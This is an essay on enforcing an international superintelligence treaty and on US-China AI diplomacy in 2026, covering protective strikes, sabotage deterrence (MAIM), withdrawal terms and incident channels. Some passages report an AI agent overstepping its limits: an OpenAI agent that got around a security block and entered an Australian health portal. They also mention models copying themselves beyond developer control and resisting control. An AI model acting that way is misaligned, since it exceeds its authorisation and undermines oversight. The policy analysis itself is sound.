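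Other members could instead match the violation by training an equally capable model. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had an "escalator clause" of this kind. In 1938 its members raised the maximum size of a battleship after Japan, which had not signed, refused to say what it was building. Matching denies the violator a lasting advantage and needs nobody's permission. But it creates more of the dangerous systems the treaty was supposed to prevent, and it may come too late if a short lead is decisive.

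### Protective actions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* goes much further than the NPT. If there were credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or about to, any member could take "protective actions". These include sabotaging the work with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could take these actions against countries that had never joined as well as against other members.

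The draft describes such attacks as a last resort. Outside emergencies, a country should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its targets and reasons, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or to retaliate for it.

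These safeguards leave a lot to the attacker's judgement. The council would review an attack only after it had begun. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a government could use a run slightly above 10²⁴ operations as a legal argument for bombing. Requirements that an attack be necessary and proportionate should exclude such a case, but the attacking government would be the first to interpret them. The draft bases the right to attack on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although the Charter refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack.

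A country would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate if it believed it had been attacked over a false accusation. An attack could also end the inspections needed to find out whether the accusation was true. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the IAEA lost track of the most dangerous uranium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar threat in 2025 that doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to disrupt any rival project that seemed about to give the rival overwhelming power. Their main example is a project in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The disruption might begin with secretly corrupting a training run, then escalate to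 open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that this red line would work. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is taking over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing without taking any step that clearly justified an attack. Foreign governments would also struggle to see the change. They could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat.

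MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, since developers can restart training from their last saved weights. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that simulated an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing.

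False alarms could be worse. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. If each side feared the other was about to make this mistake, each would have a reason to attack first. Spying to prevent such errors could also increase tension, because the same spies could steal the technology.

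MAIM also depends on how well companies protect their projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for a rival state to spy on the projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defences improved enough to make covert sabotage impossible, only missile strikes would be left.

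Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself. Powerful states would consider sabotage anyway, they argue, so agreed warning steps and better monitoring would make the situation safer. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give others time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

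Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The United States and Israel have since attacked Iran again, in February 2026, and nine months later nobody outside the country could verify where its enriched uranium was. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force against a programme they fear, but it gives little reason to expect a stable outcome.

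A treaty could make deterrence less dangerous by replacing a vague red line with one that inspectors can check. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments would then respond to an undeclared cluster before anyone had to judge how close its owner was to superintelligence.

### If the violator is a great power

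Bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, and either country could veto sanctions in the Security Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would let a majority of the treaty's own council formally find either country in breach, but the council could not force that country to comply.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a great power that cheats would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, unless members can shut down one another's chips. That damage matters more if the violator still needs to trade with other countries, and a country with much more advanced AI than the rest may not need to.

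Chip suppliers could hurt a great power more directly. The Netherlands could stop servicing the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan could stop delivering chips. These threats would be more believable against China than against the United States, which helps protect Taiwan. The most credible response to an American breach would probably be for China to resume its own AI development, though it would start from behind.

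Governments could also make themselves less vulnerable to a rival's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, compare this with the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. If a country could survive a rival's temporary lead, it would have less reason to strike on uncertain evidence, and the rival would gain less by cheating.

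### Leaving with the gains

A state could avoid most penalties by leaving the treaty before anyone proved a breach. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded the special inspection, and suspended its withdrawal with one day left. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had to wait only one more day. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a full notice period after each new announcement, and by extending that period while an inspection was outstanding.

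Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke reasons that if a non-member suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. But members that already had large clusters could break the treaty's limit within days of leaving, so a short notice period would also help a state that planned to cheat.

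*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the country would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places approved by the treaty's agency, or permanently disable them. It would remain subject to protective actions after it left. Scher and colleagues include similar terms in the MIRI agreement and cite as a precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

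Even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would sometimes let a state leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances. Finke thinks a non-member's progress in AI might count as such a change. To give members less reason to leave, Finke proposes a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits.

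The requirement to surrender chips is the hardest to enforce, because a country that has decided to leave the treaty has little reason to hand them over. Scher and colleagues suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries from the start, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. But the owner could still take home a copy of any model weights it had trained there.

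## Would the United States and China agree to such terms?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had publicly accepted limits on what it may build or inspections of its data centres.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

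CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, traces official talks on AI between the United States and China to a summit in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV's chronology shows no further step until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.

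The main result of the Beijing summit was an agreed description of US-China relations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington emphasised the deals it had made, while Beijing presented the phrase as a doctrine. The two sides also had little trust in each other on AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

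The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. (Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has ordered American officials to say "super intelligence" instead.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

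*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text uses the term AI. Such differences do little harm in a press release, but the parties to a treaty would need to agree on one text.

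Within days Trump seemed to reverse course. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected those calls and that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to work out safety rules for AI together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On military AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

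China's published account is less detailed. In *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자* (2026), a Korean-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions neither a military agreement nor joint safety rules. Both may still appear in the "action plan" that the two sides agreed to write for their relationship, but for now American officials are the only source for them.

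It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as promised. On 11 November Bessent said a dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's report mentions a session. Officials may have met on the sidelines without announcing it.

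| 2026 | What was agreed | Limit on AI | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold government talks on AI | None | None |
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | None | None |
| November, Shenzhen (Trump's account) | To work out safety rules together | None published | None published |
| November, Shenzhen (Bessent's account) | To involve a human in any major military operation | On military use, not on development | None published |

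The military pledge is the kind of promise Vaynman and Volpe recommend, because it restricts behaviour rather than capabilities. It would be hard to check, and a government could keep it and gain little safety. CCTV recounts a CNN report that an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Humans were involved throughout, but forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped to write it.

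### What each government says it wants

The American administration's first aim is to stay ahead in AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent says American companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Defense Department wants an "AI-first" military. The administration also says it wants to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings with China, which it presents as compatible with competition.

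A warning channel fits all these aims, but a common cap on training runs does not, because it would let China catch up with the United States and then hold both countries at the same level. Washington would have to decide that the added safety was worth more than its lead, and the administration has not come close to saying so publicly. Declaring large training runs in advance would be easier to accept, since the United States could do so and still stay ahead.

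China's official statements put more weight on human control and equal treatment. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official account of the September talks, Xi says the two countries should each play to their strengths and not guard against one another. This probably refers to American export controls. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked the ministry in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups.

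In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to argue for limits, but it is not a negotiating offer, and the party has not said what it would give up to reduce the danger.

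Other Chinese commentators see little reason to hurry. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported their argument that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected the United States to tighten its controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. A government that believed this would wait for its position to improve before signing anything.

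China's language of equality is also hard to reconcile with a treaty built like the NPT. China denounced the NPT as discriminatory in the 1960s and joined only in 1992, as one of the five members allowed to keep nuclear weapons. It would probably have a similar privilege under an AI version. But in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. It would have to explain to them why they should accept a permanent restriction that did not apply to China, which would be harder than defending a single limit for every country.

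The two sides are furthest apart on chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting. The United States tightened its rules on remote access the same week. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy under licence, because they were building up their own suppliers. If so, China is already giving up some computing power for independence, and offering it second-tier chips would win few concessions, though access to the best chips might still win more.

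### Is a deal possible while China is catching up?

One argument, made at the Council on Foreign Relations, is that no effective deal is possible while China expects to catch up. A country that is catching up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Stafford and Trager's model gives this some support, since in their example a laggard only one advance behind prefers to race. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, so Chinese leaders have reason to think they can catch up.

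This is a good objection to a bargain that keeps China in second place, but a weaker one to an equal limit. The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was behind, but signed SALT I in 1972, when it had largely caught up. If that precedent holds, a deal becomes more likely as China catches up. Washington, and not only Beijing, would then have to be persuaded that the American lead will not last.

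The new American chip rule will partly test the argument that China would agree to limits if it were falling behind, but not while it was catching up. If the rule slows Chinese developers and Beijing then becomes more willing to discuss limits, that will support the argument. If Beijing instead leaves the dialogue and spends more on its own chips, the wider gap will have made a deal harder. It would also count against the argument if China accepted inspectors while its companies were still gaining.

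Since the May summit, the two governments have talked without signing anything, which is almost exactly what the R Street Institute recommended, so the coming year will test that advice as well. Talks without commitments should at least produce some warnings of incidents or shared tests. If they produce neither, the case for them will be weaker.

R Street's case against signing depends on the claim that nobody could tell a compliant programme from a cheating one. The two governments could test that claim by installing a power meter or a network tap at a working data centre in each country and inviting the other side's specialists to defeat it. If the specialists failed, R Street's comparison with the secret Soviet biological weapons programme would be much weaker. If they succeeded, or if either government hid an incident it had promised to report, R Street would look right.

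Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, takes a cautious position between these views. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to their competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Other analysts told ABC that modest steps might still lead to deeper diplomacy. A prediction of slow progress is hard to refute in the short run, but it would be wrong if a frightening accident led to a quick agreement, much as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the Moscow–Washington hotline within a year.

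Those who want a treaty now, such as MIRI, think waiting is the greater danger, because algorithms improve and the stock of chips grows while governments talk. They can point out that both presidents have spoken of human control. In the CCTV programme, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compares the situation to the Cold War. He argues that the superpowers cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that no country wants AI to take over.

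The comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out how differently governments judge the risk of AI. In the 1950s, Washington and Moscow both knew that hydrogen bombs worked. Some of the people who build AI do fear it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. But Trump played down the need to slow, and the October rejection of calls to work with China is direct evidence that fear of losing control does not yet drive American policy. Supporters of a treaty usually reply that governments will become more afraid as models improve. It would be evidence against this view if serious incidents multiplied and both governments still refused even to declare their largest training runs.

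Amodei's announcement also shows why the American debate keeps returning to China. He warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security. Companies willing to slow down are therefore unlikely to do so for long without some assurance about their Chinese rivals, and only governments can negotiate that assurance.

### Agreements short of a treaty

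The incident channel is the most advanced of the lesser agreements, but its basic rules are missing. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running, but Bessent was still talking in November about creating it.

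An accident in Australia shows what such a channel could do. CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got around a security block and entered an Australian government health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage, and a message from Washington could have corrected them. But OpenAI noticed the problem only in August and did not notify Australia until 10 September.

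The warning channel will work only if companies monitor their models closely and report accidents to their own governments quickly. A rival would also learn something from each warning about what the model can do and how its safeguards failed, so both governments will be tempted to stay silent about incidents that the other is unlikely to discover. They could begin by reporting cases where silence is riskiest, such as when a model has entered the other country's networks or copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

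Shared testing is the second possibility, and Bessent has said the dialogue will cover it. Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, because each country would run similar tests on its own models and neither would have to give the other access. Tests of whether a model resists its developers' control would be the safest to share, because they reveal little of military value. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid is more sensitive, since it may reveal which weaknesses the testers know about.

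Shared tests would make it easier for American and Chinese institutes to agree on which models are dangerous. But they would not reveal cheating, because each government would report on its own companies and could leave out a model or test a weaker version.

The third step is Daley's proposal that both countries declare large training runs in advance. A useful precedent is the 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Each could compare the notices with what its own satellites detected. Satellites can't detect training runs in this way, so Daley would add monitoring to the declarations.

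The United States and China could still exchange declarations before the monitoring was ready. They would have to agree on a threshold, decide how to count operations and collect the figures from their companies, all of which a treaty would also require. If they relied on declarations alone, each government would learn only what the other chose to tell it and could miss undeclared runs.

### Would small steps lead to a treaty or replace it?

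The history of nuclear diplomacy supports both answers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, signed a partial test ban that August and opened the NPT for signature five years later. The Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the hotline to bring about the two treaties, but officials who had negotiated one agreement found it easier to begin the next. Baker's history of nuclear inspections shows a similar pattern, in which strong systems grew out of weak ones.

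After the partial test ban, testing moved underground, where it was still legal, public alarm about fallout faded, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. An AI agreement could likewise delay broader limits if it removed the most visible danger, such as accidental intrusions, but did not restrict the development of more powerful models.

Voluntary promises could also become a substitute for negotiated limits. The accord with six American companies may improve their safety practices, but it can also be used to argue that governments need not negotiate limits. The military pledge lets both presidents say that they have kept humans in control of AI, although it doesn't restrict anyone's training runs.

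A lesser agreement is more likely to lead to a treaty if it produces something the treaty would use. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions produces very little that a treaty would use. A written definition of a serious incident would be more useful, because both governments would have to negotiate its wording and would then see whether the other applied it honestly. A joint trial of monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country would be better still. Both governments would learn how much an inspection reveals before either had agreed to any.

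The main objection to a gradual approach is that it may take too long. After the 2024 Geneva meeting, there was no second round for two years, and in 2026 four months passed between an agreement to talk in Beijing and an incident channel without published rules. Gan's model suggests that the same restriction becomes harder to police as the stock of chips grows, so by the time a series of small steps led to a treaty, it might be much harder to enforce. The next opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, which will limit the attention they can give to AI.

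### What other countries can do

Countries outside the rivalry have two main ways to take part in the negotiations. One is through the UN Security Council, which met on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, to discuss AI and international security. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, briefed ambassadors on the technology's risks.

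The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every country. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could pass a similar resolution requiring them to register large clusters of chips. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the council could impose rules on other countries but not on either of them without its consent. This would divide countries into two classes, as the NPT does, but without needing the other countries to ratify a treaty. In the General Assembly every country has a vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions are not binding.

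Britain is trying a different approach. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

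The proposal doesn't specify a threshold or restrict any training runs, so it would be a set of principles rather than a treaty like the NPT. Two parts of it could still matter for such a treaty. Disclosure of incidents would extend the American–Chinese warning channel to other countries, which Australia would have had reason to welcome in June. Independent checks might give outsiders a way to confirm what companies and governments report, depending on who does the checking and what access they get.

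Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Putting principles first avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks before it has shown how they would work at home.

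The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and the European Union represents the Netherlands there. It therefore covers both leading AI powers and most of the countries that supply their chips. It decides by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block or weaken the compact. Trump's administration has shown more interest in its own agreement with nine partners. Taiwan is not a member and China would resist inviting it, so Britain would need a separate arrangement with Taiwan before any check on the chip supply could include TSMC's factories.
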